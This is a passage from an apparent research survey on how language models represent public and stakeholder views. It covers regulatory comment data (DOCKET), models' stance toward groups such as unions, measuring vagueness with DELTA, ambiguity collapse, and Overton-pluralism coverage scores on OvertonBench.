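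The researchers found and fixed a serious error in how GPT-5-mini matched comments to positions. On 274 cases with known answers, the model was right only 67 per cent of the time, because it treated comments that opposed a position as not addressing it. Once the instructions explained that opponents address a position too, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, later agreed with 92.9 per cent of 1,000 matching decisions. One person also checked ten labels from each of eleven steps and accepted 97 of the 102 they could decide on. That person saw the model's answer first, which makes agreement more likely, and the sample for each step was too small to rule out a moderate error rate.

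People choose whether to comment, and campaigns persuade many of them to. *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis* (2024) found that pressure campaigns targeted 816 of 42,426 rulemaking proceedings between 2005 and 2020, and those 816 drew 99 per cent of all comments. *Public Pressure* compares most comments to signatures on a petition. Campaigns can also change the apparent balance of opinion. *A review of public comments* examined nearly 10,000 submissions about Medicare coverage of new Alzheimer's drugs. Nearly 80 per cent of the commenters who gave an opinion opposed any coverage, and those who copied text from a form letter were much more likely to oppose it than those who wrote their own.

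Counting each form letter once prevents a campaign from dominating the data, but it gives 98,000 people the same weight as one person. DOCKET is therefore good evidence of the arguments groups make but poor evidence of how many people hold each position, so it suits a test of Overton pluralism better than a test of distributional pluralism.

### The frames each group uses

GPT-5-mini assigned one main frame to each claim. The table shows the most common frames for each group, leaving out a mixed category called "other".

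| Group | Most common frame | Next two |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Economic, 63% | Scientific 15%, legal 6% |
| Law firms | Legal, 67% | Economic 13%, scientific 5% |
| Labour unions | Safety, 39% | Economic 30%, equity 6% |
| Expert organisations | Health, 29% | Economic 25%, scientific 14% |
| Government bodies | Environmental, 23% | Economic 19%, legal 18% |
| Advocacy groups | Environmental, 44% | Health 11%, economic 10% |
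| Individuals | Environmental, 35% | Health 20%, equity 12% |

Individuals raise many concerns, but more than half of their claims are about the environment or health. By these figures, government bodies and expert organisations spread their claims more evenly, although Spangher and colleagues describe individuals as the group with the most widely spread concerns. The figures are averages, and agencies differ widely. The share of union claims about safety, for instance, varies by about 30 percentage points either side of the average.

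A frame doesn't always reveal what a group wants. In the subset of the data that the researchers used to test language models, all 60 sets of law-firm comments were written for clients, and 54 of those clients were in industry. The same company might complain about costs in its own letter and about the agency's legal authority in its lawyers' letter. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory of "information capture", in which well-funded participants dominate by arguing in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. The frames fit that theory, but they don't show that arguing this way is effective.

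Some of the labels are questionable. One real comment asked the EPA to extend a two-year sales period for older hydronic heaters indefinitely. GPT-5-mini classed it as procedural, although the reason for the request is probably economic. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four language models classified 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-aid benefits. The models identified support or opposition correctly at least 91 per cent of the time. When they chose a comment's main theme from experts' list of 17, they matched the human label only 41 to 70 per cent of the time, partly because many comments reasonably fit more than one theme.

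A fixed list can also lack the right category. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,322 submissions to a European Union consultation on digital fairness, using a model that could name new topics. They found concerns, such as age verification and digital ownership, that a fixed list would have missed. In DOCKET, about 20 per cent of individuals' claims fall under "other".

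Another weakness is that a model inferred each commenter's group from the comment's text and any affiliation it mentioned. A letter full of statutes resembles both a law firm's work and a legal argument, so the labels may exaggerate the link between law firms and legal arguments. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between industry (63 per cent economic claims) and individuals (7 per cent).

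### Differences within one proceeding

Groups might use different frames simply because they comment on different rules. Unions may write mostly about workplaces, for example, and environmental groups about wildlife. To check this, Spangher and colleagues compared groups that had commented in the same proceeding, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two groups' shares of claims in each frame, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

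H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2,

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the shares are. In its usual form, the divergence is 0 if both groups use every frame equally often and 1 if they have no frame in common. Suppose that in the invented city, the clean-air group makes three-quarters of its claims about health and a quarter about cost, while the wood-heating households do the reverse. The divergence is then about 0.19.

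The average divergence between groups in the same proceeding was 0.18 in the real data, based on 1,280 pairs of groups in 292 proceedings where at least two groups had each made five or more claims. The average across different proceedings was 0.42, so the subject of a rule matters a great deal, but groups responding to the same rule still differ. Spangher and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the divergence reflects real differences in perspective.

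That conclusion is too strong, because small samples differ by chance. Two groups with identical concerns might each make five claims about health or cost, with one group splitting them four to one and the other two to three, which would give a divergence of 0.12. Comparing random halves of a single group's claims would show how much of the 0.18 is due to chance.

### Different provisions and different evidence

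Only about a fifth of the proposed provisions in DOCKET have a matching comment. Those provisions have an average of 7.8 sets of comments but a median of two, so a few of them get most of the comments.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found even more concentration in a sample of EPA rules, where comments addressed 5.6 per cent of 12,243 proposed obligations. They write that individuals and organisations rarely engage with the same obligations in the same rulemaking, but their statistics mainly support the weaker claim that the two tend to comment on different rules. Organisations were most of the commenters on 87 per cent of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only reworded, but on 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. Within individual rulemakings, the pattern was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Fan and Yao also had to guess from comment titles which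 commenters were organisations. The evidence that opposed groups focus on different provisions of one rule is therefore weaker than the evidence that they use different frames.

Opposed groups may still agree on some provisions. Suppose the invented city's phase-out has an end date, an exemption for homes with no other heating, and a list of approved stoves. The clean-air group might write only about the date, the wood-heating households about the exemption, and the installers about the list. A summary that sorts them into "for" and "against" would hide the possibility that the clean-air group doesn't mind the exemption.

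The comments that Najera and colleagues studied show that groups can also differ in the evidence they offer. A convenience-store worker opposed the stocking rule because fresh food that customers don't buy would spoil. A dietetic intern in rural Wisconsin wrote about families who live far from shops and lack transport. Both knew something that officials might not. In DOCKET, a model classified about 30 per cent of comments, and nearly one in ten of those from individuals, as showing specialist knowledge.

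Such details sometimes end up in the final rule. One commenter told the Federal Aviation Administration that a proposed restricted area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule capped its use at 36 days. Agencies agreed fully with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, agreed partly with 11 per cent, and disagreed with 35 per cent.

### Asking models to anticipate the comments

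Spangher and colleagues used 558 proceedings to test whether language models could produce the arguments real commenters had made. Each proceeding had between 5 and 100 proposed provisions and at least three matched claims. The proceedings contained 43,371 different human claims in total. The models received the provisions but not the comments, and had to list the claims members of the public were likely to submit.

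The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All are now old, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at a low reasoning setting, so today's leading models may do better.

For each claim a model wrote, a program found up to three human claims from the same proceeding that were closest in meaning. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the two claims in each pair made the same point, related points or different points, or took opposing sides. The share of a model's claims that made the same point as a human claim ranged from 18 per cent for GPT-5 to 30 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The models reproduced between 27 and 40 per cent of the human claims.

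The 18 to 30 per cent is hard to interpret alone, because a claim that nobody submitted can still be sensible and the main results give no comparable figure for how often one person's claims match other people's. Compared with the results for style, it shows that the models matched the commenters' style much more closely than their claims. When the models wrote full comments, 72 to 82 per cent of their types of argument, such as an appeal to what a law intended, also appeared in human comments.

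The models also covered the provisions too evenly. Human commenters addressed 46 per cent of the provisions in an average proceeding, while the models covered between 78 and 99 per cent. An official who relied on a model's list would have little idea which provisions people cared about.

### Whose side the models take

Spangher and colleagues measured agreement with a group using only the pairs in which a model's claim and a human claim made the same point or took opposing sides. Agreement is the number of "same" pairs divided by the total number of these pairs. For example, if a model's anticipated comments on the invented stove ban match the wood-heating households' claims in four pairs and oppose them in six, its agreement with them is 0.4.

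| Commenter | Individuals | Industry | Advocacy | Government | Experts | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Human commenters | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 | Too few pairs | Too few pairs | Too few pairs |

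Four of the five models agreed most with government bodies, and four agreed least with labour unions. The agreement scores cover only the 21 to 33 per cent of model claims that either matched or opposed a human claim, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that a model made 68 per cent of the government's points. The unions' scores are also imprecise because each is based on only 170 to 374 pairs. For GPT-5, the margin of error for unions overlaps the margin for every other group.

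The judge is another source of doubt. When GPT-4o-mini labelled two claims as opposing, four other judges gave the same label only 18 to 33 per cent of the time, and mostly labelled the claims as related instead. Unions still came last with two other judges, but the ranking of models by overall agreement with people did not hold, so the differences between the models in the table mean little.

Low agreement with unions doesn't mean that the models overlooked them. An earlier calculation seemed to show that unions were greatly over-represented among the human claims the models matched, but it was misleading because models match a larger share of the claims in small proceedings, where many union claims were made. After correcting for this, the researchers found that every group's share of the matched claims was within a few per cent of what chance would produce. They still conclude that models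 rarely make the points that unions, advocates or individuals make, but the corrected figures support only the narrower finding that models contradict unions more often than they contradict other groups.

### Amending instead of opposing

The models' claims rarely opposed a proposal. Of GPT-5-mini's claims, 5.1 per cent opposed one, compared with 30.4 per cent of human claims. Another 85.9 per cent recommended changes, compared with 43.8 per cent of human claims, and 2.2 per cent supported a proposal, compared with 12.2 per cent.

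Its reasons also differed from people's. Procedural arguments, such as a complaint that a provision is unclear, made up 60.3 per cent of its claims and 15.7 per cent of human ones. Arguments from values made up 4.5 per cent of its claims and 26.6 per cent of human ones, and arguments from personal experience made up 0.8 per cent and 5.8 per cent. The instructions may have contributed to the difference, because being asked for points about specific requirements and thresholds invites suggestions for changing them.

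This habit would distort the invented stove dispute. A household that can't afford another heater wants no ban at all. If a system turns that objection into a request for a clearer exemption form, the council may believe a small edit would satisfy the household. The system would seem moderate and helpful, but it would have removed the position of 31 residents.

### Why the models lean this way

Part of the gap between models and people arises because models sometimes argue both sides. Of the human claims that a model matched or opposed, it did both for 18 per cent, in different claims of its own. The share was 33 per cent for union claims and 17 per cent for the rest. Counting each human claim once, by the side the model took more often, raises overall agreement from 0.53 to 0.59, still well below the 0.75 among human commenters.

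The models' default positions also vary by frame. Agreement was 0.62 for procedural arguments and 0.54 for economic ones, but 0.45 for safety and 0.43 for the environment. About three-quarters of the union claims in this test concerned safety, a much higher share than in DOCKET as a whole, partly because nearly half came from aviation proceedings. If unions had used the same mix of frames as the other groups, agreement with them would have risen from 0.44 to 0.49, closing about half the gap with the other groups' 0.54.

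Spangher and colleagues suggest that the wording of the proposals is a deeper cause. Proposed rules are full of section numbers, defined terms and legal formulas, and a model given this language may continue in the style of the lawyers and officials who usually write it. Industry and government commenters write that way too. This would explain both the procedural arguments and the scarcity of personal experience, but the researchers haven't tested it. They could do so by giving models the same proposals in everyday language.

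Alternatively, unions may ask for things that few others want. Human commenters in the same proceeding agreed with unions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent overall, but the first figure comes from only six pairs. In another comparison, which matched human claims with claims from the same agency's other proceedings, agreement was 14 per cent with unions and between 23 and 36 per cent with other groups. According to the paper's main text, models disagree with unions even more than people do, but according to its appendix, they don't when judged against these baselines. Because so few pairs come from the same proceeding, the cautious reading is that the models may only be repeating a typical commenter's view of unions, which would still be a failure if someone had asked the system to speak for a union.

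### Telling a model whom to speak for

An obvious way to represent stakeholder groups is persona prompting, or instructing a model to answer as a member of a described group. Spangher and colleagues tried seven personas, including a union, a company and an ordinary citizen. Each description named the group's typical concerns, so the union persona's focus on safety and jobs came from the prompt.

The personas changed the models' stance far more than the content of their claims. They raised the share of model claims that matched a human claim by at most 2.2 percentage points. With personas, the models covered 12 to 27 percentage points more of the human claims, but mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. Claims written for a group matched that group's real claims at 1.04 to 1.15 times the rate expected by chance, only slightly better than the 1.03 to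 1.07 times for other groups' claims.

The models' stance varied considerably by persona. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76 per cent of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51 per cent when it wrote as an individual. Combining all seven personas hides much of this variation because their effects partly cancel out. In the combined results, agreement with unions moved by about five percentage points or less for the GPT models, but rose by 18 points for Llama-3.3-70B and fell by 10 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each persona had only one short prompt, so better prompts might have a stronger effect. The researchers note that earlier experiments with survey questions found larger effects.

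Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments in other proceedings helped it more than any persona did. Its claims became more realistic, as the share that matched a human claim rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent. They did not become more varied, and the share of human claims they covered fell from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent.

For the invented city, this suggests giving the system the residents' own comments before asking it to speak for them. However, in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model was worse at representing the views of people who considered themselves a minority than everyone else's. A system given the wood-heating households' letters could still leave their main objection out of its summary, so someone should check the summary against the letters.

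## Vague and unsettled positions

Checking a summary against residents' letters is easy only when each letter states a clear position. Suppose a resident of the invented city writes to the council, "Stoves should be used responsibly." She may want people to burn only dry wood, or to leave stoves unlit on still days when smoke lingers, or she may not have decided what responsible use means. A summary that lists her as a supporter of the phase-out is wrong, because she hasn't taken that position.

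The table separates five things that are easy to confuse, using invented examples.

| What lies behind the words | Example | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| A vague position | "Stoves should be used responsibly" | She wants careful use, but her letter leaves open which uses she would stop |
| An ambiguous position | "Ban new stoves" | He wants to ban either newly made stoves or stoves in homes that don't have one yet |
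| Indecision | "My son has asthma, but my mother heats with wood" | He is undecided, for these two reasons |
| No opinion | A tick beside "ban" from someone who has never thought about stoves | She has no settled position, though a ban would affect her |
| Deliberate vagueness | Two groups jointly request "cleaner heating as soon as practicable" | Both groups support these words, but they haven't agreed on a date |

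### Vague and ambiguous wording

A statement is vague when its boundaries are unclear, so that readers cannot tell, or disagree about, which cases it covers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. An ambiguous word, by contrast, has several separate meanings. "Harmful", for instance, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

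"Ban new stoves" is ambiguous because "new" could mean newly made or newly installed. On the first reading, a household can't replace its old stove with a brand-new one, but a family that has never had a stove can install a second-hand one. On the second reading, the household can replace its stove, but the family can't install one. The writer can resolve this by saying which he meant. Vagueness is harder to remove. If the woman who wrote about responsible use explains that she meant "without bothering the neighbours", the council still doesn't know how much smoke counts as a bother.

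Many words are both vague and ambiguous, and researchers use the terms "vague" and "ambiguous" inconsistently. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that linguists distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, subjectivity, and underspecification, where a speaker leaves out a detail. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for any lack of clarity about what a rule or proposal implies.

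Unclear wording doesn't mean the writer is unsure. Someone can feel strongly that people should use stoves responsibly without having considered where responsible use ends.

### Undecided or without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Converse compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Based on votes in Congress, he estimated that 90% of its members would have stayed on the same side.

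He explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people have firm opinions that never change and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share of people with firm opinions, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2, because random answers match half the time. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. If the model held exactly for a typical question, seven in ten people would have no real opinion on it.

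The evidence for the model came from a third interview. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had real opinions on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

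To test the objection that the questions were badly written, Converse found people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. They gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on that subject, so the questions worked for people who cared about it.

But everyone else may still have had something in mind. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) summarises a theory that Zaller and Feldman proposed in 1992, in which an answer is an average of whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. The man with the asthmatic son might favour a ban after a smoky week and oppose it after seeing his mother's heating bill. His answers would look as unstable as a coin-tosser's, although he had real reasons both times. Asking for reasons can help distinguish indecision from having no opinion, but some people will make up a reason because someone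 asked.

Converse concluded that researchers describing public opinion on an issue should leave out people who have no meaningful beliefs about it. Suppose 30 of the invented city's 100 residents had picked an option at random, ten for each. Without them, 26 people support the ban, 23 the phase-out and 21 no change, or about 37, 33 and 30 per cent. The ban's lead over no change grows from five points to seven. A system that matched the original survey perfectly would present those 30 guesses as opinions. Any summary of whom a ban would affect should still include the 30 residents.

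### Vagueness that keeps a coalition together

Groups sometimes choose unclear words because clear ones would end their agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how legislators are more willing to vote for a text that can bear several meanings, because each can expect the meaning they prefer to win. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of the slogan "We are the 99%", which let people with separate grievances about debt, housing and wages protest together. In the invented city, the clean-air group might take "as soon as practicable" to mean next winter, while the stove installers take it to mean within ten years.

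The related idea of an incompletely theorised agreement often involves no vagueness. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a particular outcome, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. For example, all three stove groups might support free chimney sweeping. The clean-air group would expect less smoke, the wood-heating households fewer chimney fires, and the installers more work. The measure is precise, and only the principles behind it remain open. A faithful summary would present the measure as agreed and give each group's own reason for it.

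Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", and considers these agreements crucial to making constitutions. The joint request for cleaner heating is an agreement of this kind. A summary should report that both groups have accepted that heating should change, but shouldn't present the request as support for any particular date.

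An unclear phrase causes problems when people have to act on it. Dong and colleagues cite Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about one percentage point. The wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have required. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

### How DELTA measures vagueness

Dong and colleagues developed a measure called DELTA, which tests a statement by applying it to concrete cases. It has four steps.

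1. Choose the statements to compare, a set of realistic cases, and a varied group of raters.
2. Ask each rater whether the statement permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. Count yes as 1 and no as 0. The rater's judgement is x = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2, which is 1 for a clear "permitted", 0 for a clear "prohibited", and 0.5 if the two answers don't settle the matter.
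3. Take m, the average of the raters' judgements on the case. Their disagreement is 4m(1 − m).
4. Average the disagreement over all the cases. The result runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a less clear statement.

The formula in step 3 comes from treating each judgement as the probability of a "permitted" verdict. Two verdicts drawn independently from the group conflict with probability 2m(1 − m). This is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

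Suppose four raters judge whether the statement "Stoves should be used responsibly" permits or prohibits a pub lighting its fire on winter weekends. If two think it permits the fire and two think it prohibits it, their judgements are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so m is 0.5 and the disagreement score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If all four think it neither permits nor prohibits the fire, each judgement is 0.5, so m is still 0.5 and the score is still 1.

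These two results can be distinguished because the score is the sum of two parts. Indecision within raters is the average of 4x(1 − x), where x is a rater's judgement, and disagreement between raters is four times the variance of their judgements. The whole score comes from disagreement when the raters split two against two, and from indecision when all four answer 0.5. Judgements of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.75, with 0.5 from indecision and 0.25 from disagreement.

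A rater may answer 0.5 because a rule doesn't address the case, so "indecision" isn't always the right word. Dong and colleagues consider a rule that students can't use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater might think the rule doesn't cover her. Even if all the raters agree, with certainty, that a statement has nothing to do with a case, the formula still gives the maximum score. Letting raters choose between "I can't tell" and "it doesn't apply" would separate the two.

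The score also depends on the cases. Suppose all the raters agree that responsible use rules out burning painted furniture in January but allows a family to burn dry logs during a January power cut. Those two cases each score 0, and averaging them with the pub case gives about 0.33. The same sentence would score higher on harder cases, so two statements' scores are comparable only if the same raters tested both statements on the same cases. The rule "No wood fires from November to March" would score 0 on all three cases, even if most residents hated it.

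### Simulated raters and human ones

Asking many people about many cases is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried using language models to write the cases and simulate the raters. To check this version, they wrote 20 university speech policies and used 20 real campus controversies as cases. The policies ranged from a bare commitment to truth to a rule based on the American legal test for incitement. Thirty people, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. They were told to apply it as a referee would, whatever they thought of it. GPT-5 generated pairs of simulated stakeholders with opposing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced their answers.

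The correlation between the simulated and human rankings of the policies was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That is high enough to suggest which drafts people should look at first, but not to replace asking people. The correlation also comes from only 20 policies on one subject.

Models that rated each policy's clarity directly, on a scale from 1 to 7, matched the human ranking much less closely. They did poorly even when instructed to imagine concrete cases and people who would disagree. A dictionary-based score of the words' concreteness was almost unrelated to the human results.

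Direct ratings also failed on 20 deliberately misleading statements that Dong and colleagues modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half sounded vague but were meant to lead the simulated raters to the same verdicts, and half sounded precise but relied on terms that the raters would interpret differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding statements as the clearest, while the direct ratings put the statements in nearly the reverse order. The researchers had written the statements, the cases and the raters' outlooks to produce this pattern, so the test shows that direct ratings can favour statements that sound precise over ones that give a clear rule, but not how often this happens.

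Direct scoring designed for a particular purpose can work. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal in which models scored prediction-market contracts against a clarity checklist made for such contracts. The scores predicted fairly well which contracts people later disputed.

Another weakness of the simulated raters is that they show too little individual variation. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real person in a European survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real people. One of the two models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also played DELTA's raters. The profile accounted for about three times as much variation in its answers as in those of the real people. Asking again didn't restore the missing individual variation, since repeated answers varied only 12 per cent as much as the answers of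 people with similar profiles.

If the same happens when models apply rules, DELTA's simulated raters may exaggerate differences between stakeholder groups and fail to reproduce individuals' hesitation. A simulated landlord might always read "responsibly" the way a typical landlord would, while real landlords disagree about its meaning and are sometimes unsure.

### Whether vagueness wins support

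If vague wording helps people to compromise, vaguer proposals should win more support from opposing sides. Dong and colleagues tested this by measuring bridging, or support from groups that usually disagree. They scored each statement by the lower of two groups' agreement rates. If 80 per cent of the invented clean-air group and 30 per cent of the wood-heating households agree with a statement, it scores 0.3. A statement with 55 and 50 per cent agreement scores 0.5, although its average support is slightly lower.

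The data came from four public consultations on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One was about ride-hailing in Taiwan, and the others were about energy, housing and consumption in Austria's climate policy. The software had sorted the voters in each consultation into two groups by how they voted. There was no stable positive link between vagueness and bridging in any of the four. In the energy consultation, vaguer statements tended to be slightly worse at bridging.

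A second analysis used statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common positions for small groups. It included only British groups that started with at least one member on each side of a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents.

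Nobody compared the simulated vagueness scores with human ones in either dataset, and random errors in the scores would make a real link harder to find. Deeper divisions within some groups might also explain the weaker agreement, if those groups received vaguer statements and would have liked any statement less. A better test would show people a vague and a precise version of the same proposal.

The results are also compatible with He and colleagues' account of lawmaking. Legislators negotiate with one another and may expect to influence how officials or courts read a law later, so they have more reason than people voting on a website to accept an unclear proposal. Dong and colleagues allow that vagueness may still help political elites bargain. But the results give an AI system no good reason to describe residents' positions vaguely in the hope of making a summary more acceptable to everyone.

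### When a model settles on one meaning

Models can also cause the opposite problem by making an unclear position look precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a vague or ambiguous term, bypassing the ways people normally argue about its meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books after a law prohibited those depicting "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that a book such as the Bible is a borderline case.

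People and institutions routinely settle the meaning of vague phrases, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models deserve special concern because many people consult the same model, tend to treat its answer as final, and usually have no procedure for appealing it. A model that gives a precise meaning to a deliberately open phrase can also break up the coalition that relied on it. If a summary reports that "as soon as practicable" means next winter, the installers may withdraw their support. The paper gives examples of such harms but doesn't measure how often they happen.

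Leaving meanings open worries He and colleagues more. They study the written principles that developers use to train models, and argue that unclear ones lead to inconsistent or arbitrary decisions. They had several models judge whether responses in 5,000 scenarios complied with such principles. The models agreed more often after the researchers rewrote unclear principles or added instructions for interpreting them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that disagreement can reflect several defensible moral views. By this reasoning, a panel of models that all chose the same reading would be more worrying, because it would create a false appearance of consensus.

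Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply at different stages. If the invented council makes "Stoves must be used responsibly" a law, an inspector who visits the pub has to decide whether to fine the landlord. If the council hasn't defined "responsibly", the inspector has to, and two inspectors might treat two pubs differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. A system that summarises letters before the council votes usually doesn't have to choose, but one that helps an inspector should state which interpretation it used and who approved it, so that the landlord can challenge it.

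### Asking, offering readings and giving a verdict for each

A system can respond to an unclear question or position by asking what the person meant, setting out the possible readings, or giving a verdict for each reading. Models seem to need prompting to do any of these. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as when a television series started, with no country specified. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised most of the ambiguous ones, but they also mislabelled many clear ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models almost always answered directly, and even the best asked for clarification on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less often when given relevant passages.

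The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), more capable models tend to find more of a question's valid readings. But finding a reading doesn't ensure that a model will mention it. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, although they didn't test this. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's internal signal for ambiguity made the model more sensitive to other readings, while weakening the signal led the model to a single confident reading.

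Asking works best when the person who wrote the words is available. If an official wants a summary of the letters, the system shouldn't ask them what "Ban new stoves" means, because they can only guess. It could flag the letter so that someone contacts its writer. When a position is vague, asking about a concrete case may help more than asking for a definition. The woman who wants responsible use may not be able to define it, but she can probably say whether the pub's fire bothers her. When someone has no opinion, the question should offer "I haven't thought about it" as an answer, or the reply may be another guess.

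The two parts of a DELTA score could help the council choose a remedy. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Zhang in which more context reduced each person's uncertainty, while discussion reduced disagreement between people. The council should probably add detail to the rule if every reader is unsure about the pub, but if readers are sure and disagree, it needs to discuss which reading it wants.

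When nobody can ask the writer what they meant, the system can set out the possible readings side by side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend briefly justifying each reading and showing where the readings differ. They also describe a content-moderation method that checks each case against several paraphrases of a policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the policy's writers as borderline. A city could test a draft stove rule the same way before adopting it.

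If the user needs a decision, the system can give one for each reading. For the pub, it might answer that the fire is allowed if "responsibly" means burning dry wood in a well-kept fireplace, but not if it means lighting fires only when there is no other heating. The council could then see which choice it has to make. This becomes impractical when a proposal contains many unclear terms, since five terms with two readings each give 32 combinations. In that case, the system should set out only the readings that would change the verdict and mention the others briefly.

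## Covering the range of reasonable views

Overton pluralism requires an answer to set out the reasonable views on a question. Researchers measure this by coverage, the share of the distinct reasonable viewpoints that the answer represents. An answer that represents k of n such viewpoints has a coverage of k/n.

In the invented city, an answer that represents the ban and the phase-out but not the preference for no change has a coverage of 2/3, or 0.67. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it gives 0.69. The difference can be much larger. If 90 per cent of people hold one view and the rest hold nine others, an answer that gives only the popular view scores 0.1 unweighted and 0.9 weighted.

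The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, how to distinguish them, and when an answer represents one of them.

### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, leave most of these decisions to members of the public. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about American politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 are about subjects such as religion, family and work. The 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each took three questions, and for each question they

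- wrote their own view in a sentence or two;
- rated eight models' answers by how well each represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
- voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program then grouped participants who had voted alike, so two people count as sharing a viewpoint if they endorse the same statements, even if they write differently. For each question, the program chose the number of groups that best separated the voters. On average, participants approved 85 per cent of the statements from their own group and 49 per cent of those from other groups, so the groups are distinct but overlap.

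An answer represents a group if the members' average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). This is stricter than the paper's formal definition, which requires only that a majority of the group feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 4, 4, 1 and 1, three of them feel represented, but the average is 3, so the answer doesn't count as representing the group.

A poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues uses the example of whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Forty-nine participants supported strict rules, three wanted regulation balanced against its economic impact, and eight wanted no regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules, which represented only the 49, while Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, which represented only the three. Each response covered one of the three views,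 so both have a coverage of 0.33. When the views are weighted by their number of supporters, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

The paper's full results list four groups for this question, and the weights imply that the fourth was a single person. Counting that person as a viewpoint lowers both models' scores from 0.33 to 0.25. This matters for the whole test because only about 60 people answered each question, and the political questions split them into 9.6 groups on average, or about six people per group.

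### What the models scored

All eight models came out by spring 2025. Adjusted for question difficulty, their scores ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3 (Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the range as 0.35 to 0.41). Only Gemma differed reliably from the average. Representing exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so every model scored at least twice that, but all were far below the maximum of 1. Even if a viewpoint counts when any of the eight models represented it, the score is only 0.687.

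Coverage can be very low. On the gun-control question, participants fell into six groups. o4-mini represented two of them, including the 61 per cent who wanted stricter laws, and the other seven models represented none.

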